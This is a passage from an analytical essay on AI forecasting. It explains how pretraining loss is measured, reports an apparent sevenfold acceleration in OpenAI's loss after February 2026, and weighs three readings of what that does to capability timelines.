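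When the definitions and the evidence both change, revising in two steps is best. The first step is to update the probabilities in the old rows, and the second is to add the new rows and fill them in. Readers can then see how much of the change comes from new evidence about AI and how much from the new definitions. A short log of the date and reason for each revision is enough.

### A sevenfold acceleration

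In November 2026 OpenAI published a measure of progress that could upset the date columns. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers measure the result. Give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigned to the actual next word, "chocolate". Do this throughout a text the model hasn't seen, and average the results:

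loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or part of one), and N is the number of tokens. A lower loss means better prediction. If the correct word is "chocolate", it adds 1.39 to the sum before averaging when the model gave it a 25% chance, and 0.69 when the model gave it 50%.

OpenAI released the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. The company accepted that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis of the data for METR, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year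 after a break in February 2026, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability a model gave to the correct token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

What this does to the dates depends on how long it lasts. Take three levels that a planner had expected at the end of 2028, 2032 and 2040, and suppose that capability follows loss exactly:

| Reading of the data | Expected 2028 | Expected 2032 | Expected 2040 |
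|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stays seven times as fast | April 2027 | November 2027 | End of 2028 |
| Progress stays twice as fast | End of 2027 | End of 2029 | End of 2033 |
| A one-off gain worth one year, then the old pace | End of 2027 | End of 2031 | End of 2039 |

On the first reading, all three levels would fall in the sample grid's 2028 column, and the planner would need narrower columns to tell them apart. But capability doesn't follow loss exactly. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining.

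Loss would therefore make a poor threshold for a capability level on its own. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that has the same problem. Under the proposal, AI companies would agree on limits based on loss and other measures, and would pass each one only when they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan, of Anthropic, welcomes shared measures but points out that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning instead.

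There is also a good case that the acceleration is temporary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and, once it fixed the problem, could apply two years of ordinary research and unused computing power within a few months. The slow period before February would then exaggerate the contrast, and the dates would move closer once instead of continuing to do so. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but presents it as the explanation that alternatives must improve on.

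Something similar may have happened with reinforcement learning. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that an earlier acceleration came from developers rapidly scaling it up to match pretraining. If so, the long-run trend moved forward by less than a year in total. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures around the time reasoning models appeared, but none on a fourth, a coding test with few attempts and no outside tools. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) observes that progress at OpenAI and Anthropic sped up once each, by about a factor of two, at different times. That looks more like two companies making the same advance than like progress that keeps getting faster.

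The strongest reason to take the first reading seriously is that AI now does a growing share of AI research, so this acceleration could reinforce itself in a way that earlier ones could not. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks AI could contribute to a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027. A planner might give the first reading a 15% chance. That would add 15 percentage points of probability to the 2028 column for the capability level expected in 2040, enough to justify training the inspectors early.

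The next year of data should help separate the three readings. During 2027, OpenAI's loss on the same code would fall by about 0.16 if progress stays seven times as fast, 0.04 if it stays twice as fast, and 0.02 if it returns to the old pace. The last two may be hard to tell apart with only a few new models, but the first should be obvious by summer.
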